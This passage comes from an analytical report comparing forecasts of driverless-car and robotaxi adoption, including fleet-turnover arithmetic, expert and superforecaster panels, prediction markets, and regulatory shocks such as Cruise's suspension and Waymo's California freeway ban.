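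The forecast therefore depends largely on future prices, which the survey could not measure. If the price falls by 5% a year, a driverless car that starts at $40,000 costs about $19,000 when such cars reach half the market and $9,000 in 2050. Unless conventional cars became cheaper at a similar rate, many households in the simulation would have been offered a driverless car for less than an ordinary one, a choice that the survey did not include.

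There is a similar gap at the start of the curve. The lowest share of friends or neighbours with a driverless car that the survey asked about was 30%, but the simulation began with none. The simulation's early years, which matter most in a model driven by imitation, therefore rely on extrapolating the answers to conditions that respondents did not consider.

The respondents had also probably never ridden in a driverless car. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that this makes intentions hard to measure, which is why they paid so much attention to word of mouth. They told respondents to assume that the two cars differed only in automation and cost. A real buyer would find out whether the car would drive in snow, how long it waited at junctions and how much it cost to insure. In the survey, 58% said they would be uncomfortable switching to a driverless car, but a week of using one could make respondents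 more or less comfortable. The simulation included satisfaction after purchase, but the researchers had to choose the percentage themselves.

The simulation assumed that Level 5 cars would go on sale in 2021, but no company sold one then and none does now, so the 15.5 years have not begun. The simulation also let every household without a driverless car reconsider buying one each year, whatever the age of its current car. Real households usually wait until they need to replace a car.

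### How slowly the fleet changes

That wait limits how fast any new feature can spread among private cars. Americans buy around 16 million new cars a year. Arbib and Seba (2017), in *Rethinking Transportation 2020-2030*, a report for the think tank RethinkX, put the number of passenger vehicles in the United States at 247 million. If every new car had a feature from tomorrow, and each one replaced a car without it, the feature would reach half the fleet in:

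(247 million ÷ 2) ÷ 16 million = 7.7 years

New features appear in only some new cars at first. According to Litman's *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions* (2026), air bags were introduced in 1973 and took 25 years to reach all new American cars, and they did so only because a federal rule required them. If a feature's share of sales rose steadily from zero to 100% over 25 years, the feature would take nearly 20 years to reach half the fleet, even if none of the equipped cars were scrapped in that time.

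Forecasts should show the driverless share of travel rising sooner than the driverless share of vehicles, because people drive new cars more than old ones. Litman gives averages of 15,000 miles in a car's first year, 10,000 in its tenth and 5,000 in its fifteenth. Cars more than ten years old make up about half the fleet but only a fifth of the mileage. Ten years after a feature became standard on all new cars, it would therefore be in about half of all cars and in use for up to 80% of the miles driven.

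Litman, of the Victoria Transport Policy Institute in Canada, has been publishing and revising these projections since 2013. He bases them on how quickly earlier car technologies spread. Automatic transmissions took about 50 years to reach 90% of new American cars, and hybrids made up only about 4% of sales after 25 years. Litman expects driverless cars to take longer than most earlier technologies because they are more complex and expensive. In the April 2026 edition, he assumes that Level 5 cars will go on sale in the late 2020s, at a high price and with limited abilities.

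| Decade | New sales | Fleet | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030s | 2–5% | 1–2% | 1–4% |
| 2040s | 20–40% | 10–20% | 10–30% |
| 2050s | 40–60% | 20–40% | 30–50% |
| 2060s | 80–100% | 40–60% | 50–80% |

In the summary, Litman says that half of new vehicles will probably be autonomous by 2045 and half the fleet by 2060. The table implies a later date than 2045, since autonomous vehicles make up at most 40% of sales in the 2040s. Parts of the text also seem to be old. The 2026 edition still contains the prediction that, "optimistically", autonomous vehicles will be safe and reliable by 2025, which an Australian government report cited from the 2021 edition.

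In *Forecasting fully automated vehicles and active safety, driver assistance and connectivity features* (2021), the Australian government's transport research bureau, BITRE, collected seven forecasts of the Level 4 and 5 share of new vehicle sales, discarded the highest as an outlier and averaged the rest. The average reached 8.6% in 2035. BITRE then extended it to 2070 along a logistic curve. It set the curve's ceiling at 85%, reasoning that some Australians would never want to pay for the technology.

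BITRE estimated the fleet from sales using a survival curve, which gives the proportion of cars still on the road at each age up to 44 years. For each past year, the model multiplies the number of cars sold by the share that were driverless and by the proportion still in use, then adds up the results to get the number of driverless cars in the fleet. In most versions, the driverless share of the fleet lags about ten years behind the driverless share of sales.

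| Assumptions | Half of new sales | Half of the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Base case (Level 4 on sale from 2026) | 2047 | 2057 |
| Level 4 on sale from 2031 | 2052 | 2062 |
| Growth to 2035 twice as fast | 2042 | 2052 |
| Growth three times as fast, ceiling of 100% | 2035 | 2044 |

With a ceiling of 30%, adoption never reaches the level that defines either date. BITRE describes its base case as "the product of multiple guesses by experts". That description is fair, because averaging forecasts adds no observations of people buying driverless cars.

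BITRE's dates for sales and the fleet are within three years of Litman's, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because BITRE averaged six forecasts and Litman's 2021 projections were one of them. Both also assume that driverless cars will spread as earlier features did, through sales of new vehicles. The turnover calculation is more reliable than the adoption curves that feed into it, because car sales and scrappage are well recorded. This calculation gives good reason to doubt any forecast that most privately owned cars will be driverless within ten years.

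### Why robotaxis can move faster

This limit affects robotaxis less because each one drives so much. *ReThinking Transportation*, a summary of the think tank RethinkX's forecast, assumes 100,000 miles a year for a shared driverless car and 10,000 for one owned by an individual. At those rates, one robotaxi could do the driving of ten private cars, and nobody would have to wait for the ten to wear out.

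Waymo's cars do not yet drive that far. Dividing the company's mileage last spring by its June fleet gives roughly 52,000 miles a year per car, and the November figures give about 70,000. At 60,000 miles a year each, 5.5 million robotaxis, equal to about a third of one year's new car sales, could drive a tenth of the miles Americans drive. It would take about 25 million driverless private cars with average mileage to do the same.

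Empty driving reduces the number of private cars each robotaxi can replace. Waymo's cars in California were empty for nearly half their miles last summer. If that rate held everywhere, replacing a tenth of today's driving would take about 11 million robotaxis, and total traffic would rise. Demand also peaks at rush hour, so a city needs enough robotaxis for its busiest time, even if many are idle at noon.

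A larger obstacle is that most households already own a car. Once they have paid for it, another trip costs them only fuel and wear, and a robotaxi has to compete with that cost. Litman expects driverless taxis to be cheaper than human-driven ones but more expensive than driving one's own car, so he expects many suburban and rural households to keep owning cars. If so, robotaxis could take over much of the taxi market within a few years and still account for a small share of all travel. They would gain a larger share only if they became so cheap that people stopped using cars that still worked.

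### RethinkX's forecast for 2030

In a 2017 report, Arbib and Seba forecast that driverless electric cars owned by fleets would provide 95% of American passenger miles by 2030, "within 10 years of regulatory approval". They called the change inevitable.

They argued that people would switch to shared fleet cars because they would be cheaper. A fleet car used ten times as much as a private one would spread its purchase price over far more miles, and they expected electric cars to last 500,000 miles with low bills for energy, maintenance and insurance. Competition between fleets would push fares down towards cost. They calculated that by 2021 each mile in a newly bought car would cost four to ten times as much as a mile in a shared one, and that even running a car the household already owned would cost two to four times as much. The average family would save more than $5,600 a year by switching.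 As more people switched, the service would improve and become cheaper still, while private cars would become more expensive to keep.

Fleet turnover did not limit the forecast because the comparison was with a car already owned. Arbib and Seba expected Americans to abandon nearly 100 million existing cars before they wore out, and the total number of passenger vehicles to fall from 247 million to 44 million. Privately owned petrol and diesel cars would make up 40% of the remaining vehicles but provide only 5% of the miles. Litman objects that such forecasters extrapolate from digital cameras and smartphones, which people replace often, and present their conclusions with unjustified certainty.

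RethinkX's forecast also requires full cars. If 40% of the 44 million vehicles are private, about 26 million are left for the fleets. RethinkX expects Americans to travel 6 trillion passenger miles in 2030 (the 2017 report prints "billion", evidently by mistake). To serve 95% of that, each fleet car would have to provide about 216,000 passenger miles. If it drove 100,000 miles a year, it would need to carry more than two passengers on average, counting the miles driven empty to pick someone up. Waymo's cars in California drive empty too much to come close to this.

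Whether the forecast has failed depends partly on how one reads its condition. Arbib and Seba chose 2030 on the assumption that regulators would approve driverless cars by about 2020. Elsewhere they counted ten years from "widespread" approval, without saying how many states that would take. Duboz and colleagues date permits for American robotaxis to carry passengers from 2022, which would move the deadline to 2032. A stricter reader could say that the ten years have not yet started, which would leave the forecast without a deadline. The cost claim had its own date, 2021, and in that year no driverless service was offering rides to the public nationwide at a fraction of the cost of running a car.

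At their latest weekly rates, Waymo's and Tesla's cars together drive about 400 million miles a year, if all of Tesla's miles are driverless. That is about 0.012% of the miles Americans drive, and the share of passenger miles is probably lower because the cars so often drive empty. To reach 95% by the end of 2030, the share would have to double thirteen times in four years, or about once every four months. Waymo's mileage has recently been doubling about every ten months.

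## Asking experts, forecasters and markets

Adoption models often rely on expert opinion for inputs such as the year Level 4 cars will go on sale. Forecasters can instead ask people directly how much deployment to expect. The answers depend on who takes part, whether participants see each other's views, and what they gain from being right.

### Delphi panels and one-off surveys

In a Delphi panel, an organiser puts the same questions to each expert separately and then sends everyone a summary of the group's answers. The experts can revise their answers, and the organiser may repeat the process until the answers stop changing. A senior or talkative expert has less influence than in a meeting. But the experts usually gain nothing from being right, and the final figures don't show whether an expert who moved towards the group's median had learned something or only wanted to avoid standing out.

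The transport consultancy Fehr & Peers ran a Delphi panel in early 2018 with 27 specialists from universities, public agencies, technology firms and its own staff. The firm's *What do Leading Transportation Experts Say About AV Travel in 2050?* reports that the panel expected autonomous vehicles to make up a larger share of the fleet in 2050 than the average of about 60% predicted in other studies. The panel also expected parking costs to halve, although members disagreed widely about parking, operating costs and public transport. Fehr & Peers therefore advised planners to prepare for a range of scenarios.

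Nobody can check a forecast for 2050 for another 24 years, so the members' only feedback was each other's opinions. The forecast of a 60% share in 2050 already looks too high. It is well above Litman's range for the 2050s, and it would require most new cars to be driverless by about 2040, because the fleet lags about a decade behind sales.

A one-off survey is cheaper, but its value depends on choosing people who know the subject. In the Kent Clark Center's *Autonomous Cars*, leading economists gave their views on driverless cars. José Scheinkman of Columbia University thought it too optimistic to expect most of the benefits within a decade. Richard Thaler of the University of Chicago replied, "I am confident that I have no idea", and added that it was not an economics question. If the survey had required a number, Thaler's guess would have counted as much as anyone else's.

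Vague wording can also make poll results hard to interpret. In a Gallup poll in autumn 2025, 31% of Americans expected driverless cars to be in common use within five years, up from 19% in 2018, according to Gizmodo's *Most Americans Believe Driverless Cars Are Coming for Everyone Else*. Another 34% expected it within six to ten years. People have become more optimistic, but "common" has no agreed threshold, so two people who expect the same number of robotaxis could give Gallup different answers.

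### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids some of these problems by asking for numbers and publishing rules for judging them. FRI has surveyed the panel about once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys, which 339 experts answered: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. FRI also surveyed 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, who were among the most accurate forecasters in earlier tournaments.

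FRI pays experts about $167 per survey, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8, whatever they answer. It also gives prizes for well-argued explanations and for accuracy, which it scores so that people do best by reporting what they believe. But it can't score a forecast for 2030 until 2031. People are also unlikely to spend long on any one question. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey of five or six questions, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes, not counting any research outside the survey page.

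People with strong views may also be more willing to take part. Among the experts, 28% of those who responded and 14% of those invited had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good. FRI reweighted the answers to correct for such differences, and the results barely changed.

However, reweighting cannot add knowledge that the experts lack. FRI chose its experts for their work on AI, and few are likely to know much about running a taxi fleet. If company reports don't settle the ride-hailing question, FRI plans to consult at least three specialists in driverless vehicles from outside the panel.

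In the first survey, in summer 2025, FRI asked what "percentage of U.S. ride-hailing trips" would be "provided by autonomous vehicles that are classified SAE Level 4 or above" in 2027 and in 2030. Each person gave a median, a lower quartile (with a 25% chance of the share being lower) and an upper quartile (with a 25% chance of it being higher). FRI then took the median of each figure within each group.

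| Group and year | Median forecast | Middle half of people's medians | Typical lower and upper quartiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2027 | 7% | 3–15% | 2.3–15% |
| Superforecasters, 2027 | 2% | 1–5% | 1.0–4.2% |
| Public, 2027 | 5% | 1.6–13.3% | 2.0–8.6% |
| Experts, 2030 | 20% | 10–40% | 8–35% |
| Superforecasters, 2030 | 8% | 3–25% | 4–20% |
| Public, 2030 | 12% | 5–29% | 5–20% |

The third column shows how much people disagreed, and the last shows how unsure a typical person was. Among the experts, disagreement and individual uncertainty contributed about equally to the overall spread. When Murphy and colleagues combined all the experts' distributions for 2030, the middle half ran from 6.9% to 46.2%. They caution that combining forecasts this way can give a poorly calibrated result even if each forecast is well calibrated.

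The public expected a smaller driverless share than the experts did, but its medians were well above the superforecasters'. It also expected less progress than the experts did on most of the panel's AI questions.

### Reasons for high and low forecasts

People with high forecasts pointed out that Level 4 taxis already worked and had a good safety record, and that their passenger numbers were more than doubling each year. They expected more driving to produce more data, which would make the cars safer and allow faster expansion. Some thought that lower fares would attract riders, or that the Trump administration would ease regulation.

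People with low forecasts pointed out that companies had often promised too much. Some argued that each new city needed its own preparation, down to individual junctions, and that success in Phoenix or Miami would not carry over easily to Boston or Chicago. Others cited snow, differing state rules, opposition from drivers, and fares that one person put at 30–40% above those of Uber and Lyft.

A forecaster's view of Tesla could change a forecast more than any of these considerations. One expert started from Waymo's plan to grow from 1,500 cars to 3,500 by the end of 2026 and assumed that growth would continue at the same rate, reaching 8,200 cars by the end of 2027 and 104,000 by the end of 2030. At about 24 rides per car per day, Waymo would provide 1.4% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2027 and 18% at the end of 2030. The expert then raised the forecast because Tesla, which already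 had the factories, might deploy five times as many cars as Waymo. If Tesla did that by the end of 2027 and its cars were equally busy, the two companies' combined share would be about 8.6%.

The expert's calculation for Waymo has held up well, since it implies 588,000 rides a week at the end of 2026, which is within FutureSearch's range. The adjustment for Tesla has not been accurate so far. In November 2026 Tesla's registered driverless fleet in Texas was about a third the size of Waymo's national fleet.

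### Why the experts were above Mayland

Mayland forecast 2.2% for 2027, based on the share doubling every year. This was less than a third of the experts' median. As one of LEAP's researchers, he had read the panel's written explanations, and he gave FRI a reason for the gap that he called speculative. He said other forecasters expected rapid progress in AI to bring equally rapid deployment of driverless cars. He compared AI to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because regulation and other practical obstacles slow the use of AI.

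The survey may have encouraged people to make that connection. It also asked about three scenarios for AI in 2030. The moderate and rapid scenarios included Level 5 taxis, but the slow one did not, so the survey asked anyone who expected at least moderate progress to imagine cars that could drive anywhere.

The groups' other answers only partly support Mayland's explanation. Superforecasters expected 14% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario in 2030, while experts expected 23% and the public 26%. Superforecasters also gave the lowest forecasts for driverless taxis, which fits Mayland's explanation. But the public expected fewer driverless rides than the experts did, despite giving the highest forecast for rapid AI progress.

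Drug development is also slow and heavily regulated, yet superforecasters were more optimistic about it than experts were. Superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to provide 45% of sales of recently approved American drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%. So general caution about regulation and physical obstacles can't explain the whole gap between the two groups' taxi forecasts. Different assumptions about Tesla could explain much of it, because adding a second, larger fleet to Waymo's trend would raise a forecast from near Mayland's to near the experts'.

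### What the figures favour in late 2026

Superforecasters' past success is not enough to settle the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts performed about equally well overall on 38 questions from 2022 that were settled by mid-2025. Questions due by 2030 will help show whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over five to eight years, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

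The actual share is better evidence, but the 0.27% base rate that FRI gave the panel needs correcting first. Murphy and colleagues label it as a figure for late 2024, but they calculated it from the 250,000 weekly rides that Waymo reported in April 2025 (about 36,000 a day) and an estimated 13.6 million daily ride-hailing trips nationwide. If Waymo gave about 160,000 rides a week in late 2024, its share then was about 0.17%.

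The earlier estimate that Waymo now has about 1.0% of the market relied on that label, so it is too high. At 600,000 rides a week, Waymo has 0.63% of a market of 13.6 million trips a day. Tesla would add another 200,000 rides a week if all its miles are driverless, bringing the total to 0.84%. A share that doubled every year from April 2025 would now be about 0.81%, so Mayland's growth rate still fits if Tesla's rides count.

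The forecasts for 2027 are easier to compare as weekly rides, assuming that the market stays the same size:

| Forecast for 2027 | Share | Rides a week |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2% | 1.9 million |
| Mayland | 2.2% | 2.1 million |
| Public | 5% | 4.8 million |
| Experts | 7% | 6.7 million |

Waymo and Tesla together now provide about 800,000 rides a week. If that number doubles over 2027, it will average about 1.2 million a week, or 1.2% of trips, and end the year at 1.7%. That average would be well below the typical expert's lower quartile of 2.3% and just above the typical superforecaster's 1.0%. If Waymo had its planned 20,000 cars and each was as busy as its cars are now, they would provide about 2.7 million rides a week, and other companies would have to provide 4 million more to match the experts' median.

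Mayland and the superforecasters therefore look more accurate than the experts for 2027, although even the lower forecasts may prove too high. The evidence for 2030 is weaker. Driverless rides would have to more than double every year from now to reach the experts' 20% by the end of 2030, and grow about 75% a year to reach the superforecasters' 8%. If they grew 50% a year, California's recent rate, their share would reach only 4.3%, but Tesla's driverless service is less than a year old and could still change the national trend.

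Recent progress in AI also supports Mayland's view that deployment can lag behind capability. In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of the software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long they would take a human expert. The groups' medians were between three and four hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a model reached three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. In the same year, Waymo's growth in rides was slowing. This is a short period, and better AI could still speed up deployment later.

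In that survey FRI repeated a question from 2025 for the first time, asking about AI's overall effect on society by 2040. Experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates. The panel had not yet updated its forecasts for driverless taxis, so it is not known whether the experts have lowered theirs in response to the slower growth.

### A rolling forecast on Metaculus

People on a forecasting platform can revise their forecasts as news arrives. They usually earn points and a public record of accuracy, and sometimes prizes. Many tournaments use questions that close quickly so that participants soon learn how they did. Good Judgment (2018), for example, ran a contest on new vehicle technology with questions that closed within a year. Questions about deployment can stay open much longer, and participants may lose interest and stop updating their forecasts.

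In September 2020 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2020) asked when self-driving taxis would be available to its users. In late December 2024, the median forecast from 196 forecasters was 16 November 2026. The middle half of the forecast ran from June 2025 to November 2028, with a 6.5% chance of a date after 2034. By 18 January 2025 the median was 23 December 2026.

The median date moved back by more than a month in about four weeks, but the forecasters had not necessarily received bad news. Suppose someone always gives a 3% chance that the service will arrive in the coming month. Their median wait is then always about 23 months, the same as the forecasters' in December 2024, so their predicted date moves back a month for every month that passes without the service arriving.

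The median date has passed, but the question isn't scheduled to close until December 2034. Metaculus users in Phoenix and San Francisco could already take driverless taxis when the forecasters chose 2026, so the forecasters evidently expected the question to require wider availability. A judge would need the resolution criteria, not just the title, to decide whether Waymo's expansion since then is enough for the forecast to have come true.

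### How market prices become probabilities

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens. Suppose a contract costs 30 cents and pays $1 if driverless cars provide a fifth of American ride-hailing trips in 2030. Someone who thinks the chance is 40% expects to gain 10 cents by buying it. Someone who thinks the chance is 20% can pay 70 cents for the opposite contract, which pays $1 if the event doesn't happen, and also expects to gain 10 cents. Their trades push the price up or down, and observers read a price of 30 cents as a chance of about 30%.

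A market price, unlike a survey median, depends more on the people who bet more. That helps if those people are well informed, but a rich enthusiast can move the price just as much. Traders can also sell before the outcome is known, so they may profit by guessing what others will pay after Tesla's next announcement rather than by forecasting 2030 correctly.

Prices become less reliable when the outcome is years away, because traders could earn interest on the money elsewhere. If everyone agrees that the chance is p, interest is r a year and the contract lasts t years, buying is worthwhile only if the price is below:

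p ÷ (1 + r)^t

Betting against the event is worthwhile only if the price is above:

1 − (1 − p) ÷ (1 + r)^t

Between these two prices, traders who care only about their expected return would do better to leave their money in the bank. With interest at 4% a year, the range is:

| Time until payment | If the true chance is 2% | If the true chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.9 to 5.8 cents | 48 to 52 cents |
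| 4 years | 1.7 to 16 cents | 43 to 57 cents |
| 10 years | 1.4 to 34 cents | 34 to 66 cents |

An event with a 2% chance could trade at 15 cents for years, because betting against it would earn less than a savings account. Unlikely events are especially prone to this because a few optimists can push the price up cheaply, while a sceptic has to tie up 85 cents to win 15. A market can reduce the problem by paying interest on traders' deposits.

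Thin trading makes prices even less reliable. If the highest offer from a buyer is 10 cents and the lowest from a seller is 25, the market gives only a wide range, and the last recorded price may be weeks old. Thin trading also limits the reward for careful research. If a specialist finds a contract selling for 50 cents that is worth 60, but can buy only $500 worth before the price rises, the expected profit is $100. If the contract is about 2030, the specialist may have to wait four years to collect it.

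## How regulators, accidents and opposition change the pace

The forecasting methods described so far mostly treat growth as gradual, but one crash or permit decision can stop a fleet within a day. Such a shock usually starts with an event on the road, after which a company, its owner or a regulator decides whether to restrict the service. The restriction may last a day or become permanent.

| Shock | Who acted | What stopped | For how long |
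|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal Uber test crash, March 2018 | Uber, then Arizona's governor | All of Uber's road tests | Nine months, and permanently in Arizona |
| Cruise dragging, October 2023 | California's regulators, then Cruise | All of Cruise's driverless cars | Permanently |
| San Francisco power cut, December 2025 | Waymo | Service in San Francisco | About a day |
| Construction zones, May 2026 | Waymo | Freeway driving | At least 37 days |
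| Construction zones, November 2026 | California's regulator, then Waymo | Freeway driving | No end date |

### Uber and Cruise

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety monitor on board killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, and that the monitor had been looking at a phone. Uber stopped its road tests in every city. Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing there on 26 March, and Uber closed its Arizona operation in May. It resumed road tests in Pittsburgh that December, at low speed and with two employees in each car, and agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora two years later.

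Toyota also paused its American road tests, but Waymo kept driving in the suburbs of Phoenix. Waymo opened a paid service there, with human monitors in the cars, about two weeks before Uber resumed testing. The crash delayed Uber by at least nine months, but any effect on Waymo's progress is hard to see.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was already carrying the public in cars with nobody at the wheel. In August 2023 the CPUC allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

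Cruise met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. The DMV later said that Cruise had shown its officials video only up to the first stop, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm hired to investigate concluded that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

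On 24 October 2023 the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and testing. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars in other states too. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff in December. In 2024 it put cars back on the road, but only with people at the wheel. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business on 10 December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, and cited the cost of expansion and growing competition. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, calls Cruise the industry's first American leader.

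The DMV did not extend the suspension to Waymo. In January 2024, 79 days after suspending Cruise, it allowed Waymo to deploy driverless cars in parts of Los Angeles. By May, Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week nationwide. A forecast of all companies' combined rides for 2025 could still have been about right, even though a forecast of Cruise's rides would have been completely wrong.

### The San Francisco power cut

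On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. But Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) says Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city, so the larger figure probably counts some cars more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and Waymo vehicles delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes.

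Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), which Brooks quotes, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the San Francisco outage, but that a surge of requests delayed the replies. Waymo suspended service that evening and resumed it a day later, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

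The CPUC questioned Waymo for months. At a conference in January, a Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). A judge at the commission also asked Waymo how many stoppages there had been and how long they lasted. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, told the commission that the city's records did not fully show how the stalled cars had affected emergency services.

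In April 2026 the California DMV adopted stricter rules for every company (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Emergency officials can now order a company to clear its cars from an area within two minutes, and violations can lead to permit limits or suspension, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The DMV was already working on the rules before the power cut. It had published a draft a year before adopting them, and a later comment period closed two days before the outage.

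The same rules opened California to driverless heavy trucks. FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* attributes their earlier absence partly to organised labour, which had repeatedly supported bills to restrict or ban them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed at least one such bill. A forecaster who expected union opposition to keep the trucks out would have needed to follow the DMV as well as the legislature.

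### The approval of August 2026

A company needs two approvals to charge for driverless rides in California. The DMV decides whether the cars are safe enough for public roads, and the CPUC then reviews the company's plan for protecting passengers. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026) lists the dates of Waymo's applications, which can be used to calculate the waiting times.

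| Application | Filed with the CPUC | CPUC approval | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paid driverless service | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 |
| Los Angeles and more of the Peninsula | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
| More of the Peninsula and San José | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
| Wider Northern and Southern California, and the Ojai vehicle | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

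A forecaster who had used the two previous expansions as a base rate would have expected the latest approval in March 2026, five months too early. Waymo had also taken longer to apply. It filed the two earlier requests within nine days of the DMV's approval, but this time it waited 68 days, and the power cut happened during that wait. In May, CPUC staff asked for more information about rider safety during disruptions, which suggests that the power cut caused some of the delay. But they also asked about children riding alone, so it is unclear how much of the delay the power cut caused.

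San Diego's public transport agency had protested the application. It cited the power cut, argued that Waymo would harm the taxi trade, and wanted local governments to have a say. CPUC staff rejected the protest because the commission had already settled those policy questions or left them to other proceedings. Even strong local opposition in California may therefore not enable a city to block an expansion.

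Deployment quickly followed the CPUC's approval. Waymo opened to the public in San Diego 18 days after the decision. It had planned to carry its first riders there in mid-2026, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the decision also covered Sacramento and wider areas around San Francisco and Los Angeles. In late October Waymo began adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five places, three of them in California, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

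An approval lets Waymo serve more places but doesn't give it more cars. If the fleet stays the same size, a wider area can mean longer drives between customers. A large financing can pay for more cars, and it can also help a company survive a halt. The power cut evidently didn't deter investors, since Waymo raised $16 billion about six weeks later. Cruise depended heavily on GM, and its robotaxi business ended when GM stopped funding it.

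### The freeway ban

In April 2026 Waymo's cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May seven more cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day and decided on 8 June to issue a recall, a formal notice that vehicles have a safety defect, with a plan to fix it. Waymo owns all its cars, so it could send new software to all 3,871 within two weeks, according to its filing with NHTSA, the federal road safety agency (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

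The filing dates the first return to freeways to 25 June, 37 days after the halt. But *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return on 29 July, 71 days after the halt. The earlier date may refer to a limited restart and the later one to wider service.

The software update did not solve the problem. Rivers reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101. The next day another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, but the order became public only on 17 November, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the order applies to the company's deployment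 and driverless-testing permits.

Waymo then stopped freeway trips in other states too. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Within days it also issued two recalls covering its whole fleet, as *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported on 21 November. One concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had already fixed. The other concerned the closed lanes, and the only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways. The DMV wants proof that Waymo's cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, and has set no date for a decision.

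The DMV barred Waymo only from freeways and let city-street service continue, so this is a much smaller shock than Cruise's suspension. The lighter restriction doesn't necessarily mean the DMV has become more lenient, because Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the freeway incidents and the DMV did not accuse it of withholding evidence. The ban should reduce miles more than rides, since freeway trips tend to be long. Rivals have little room to gain in California, where Waymo is the only company with a deployment permit, according to a California State Assembly paper.

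### Places that keep driverless cars out

Elsewhere, the law can keep a service from starting. New York City let Waymo test up to eight cars in August 2025, but only with a trained specialist at the wheel. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited driverless taxi services in the rest of the state, then withdrew the plan in February because it lacked support in the legislature. Taxi drivers had campaigned against it.

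Boston councillors proposed an ordinance in 2025 that would require a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle, which would allow Waymo's cars but not driverless operation. Waymo also needed Massachusetts to make driverless service legal. In March 2025, Waymo announced that it would open to the public in Washington in 2026, although the District's rules still required a person in the car. In early 2026 it was still pressing for the rules to change. Both cities have many potential passengers, so a forecaster can't assume that companies will enter cities in order of demand.

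The effect on a national forecast is easier to estimate for New York than for the others. Uber and Lyft provide about 20 million trips a month there, or roughly 660,000 a day, which is about 5% of the 13.6 million daily trips that FRI's researchers estimated for the whole country. As a hypothetical example, if driverless cars would take a fifth of New York's trips by 2031 once the law allowed them, opening the city would add one percentage point to the national share. If the chance of that happening in time were 40%, a forecaster should add 0.4 points to the average forecast. A conditional forecast would give a separate figure for each outcome, so that readers could update it when the legislature acts.

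### Federal law and China

The American federal government sets safety standards for vehicles, while states decide who may operate them on their roads. In September 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have stopped states from setting their own design rules for driverless cars and let each manufacturer sell up to 100,000 exempted cars a year. A similar Senate bill never reached a full vote. Some senators had safety objections before the Uber crash, so the crash alone doesn't explain the bill's failure.

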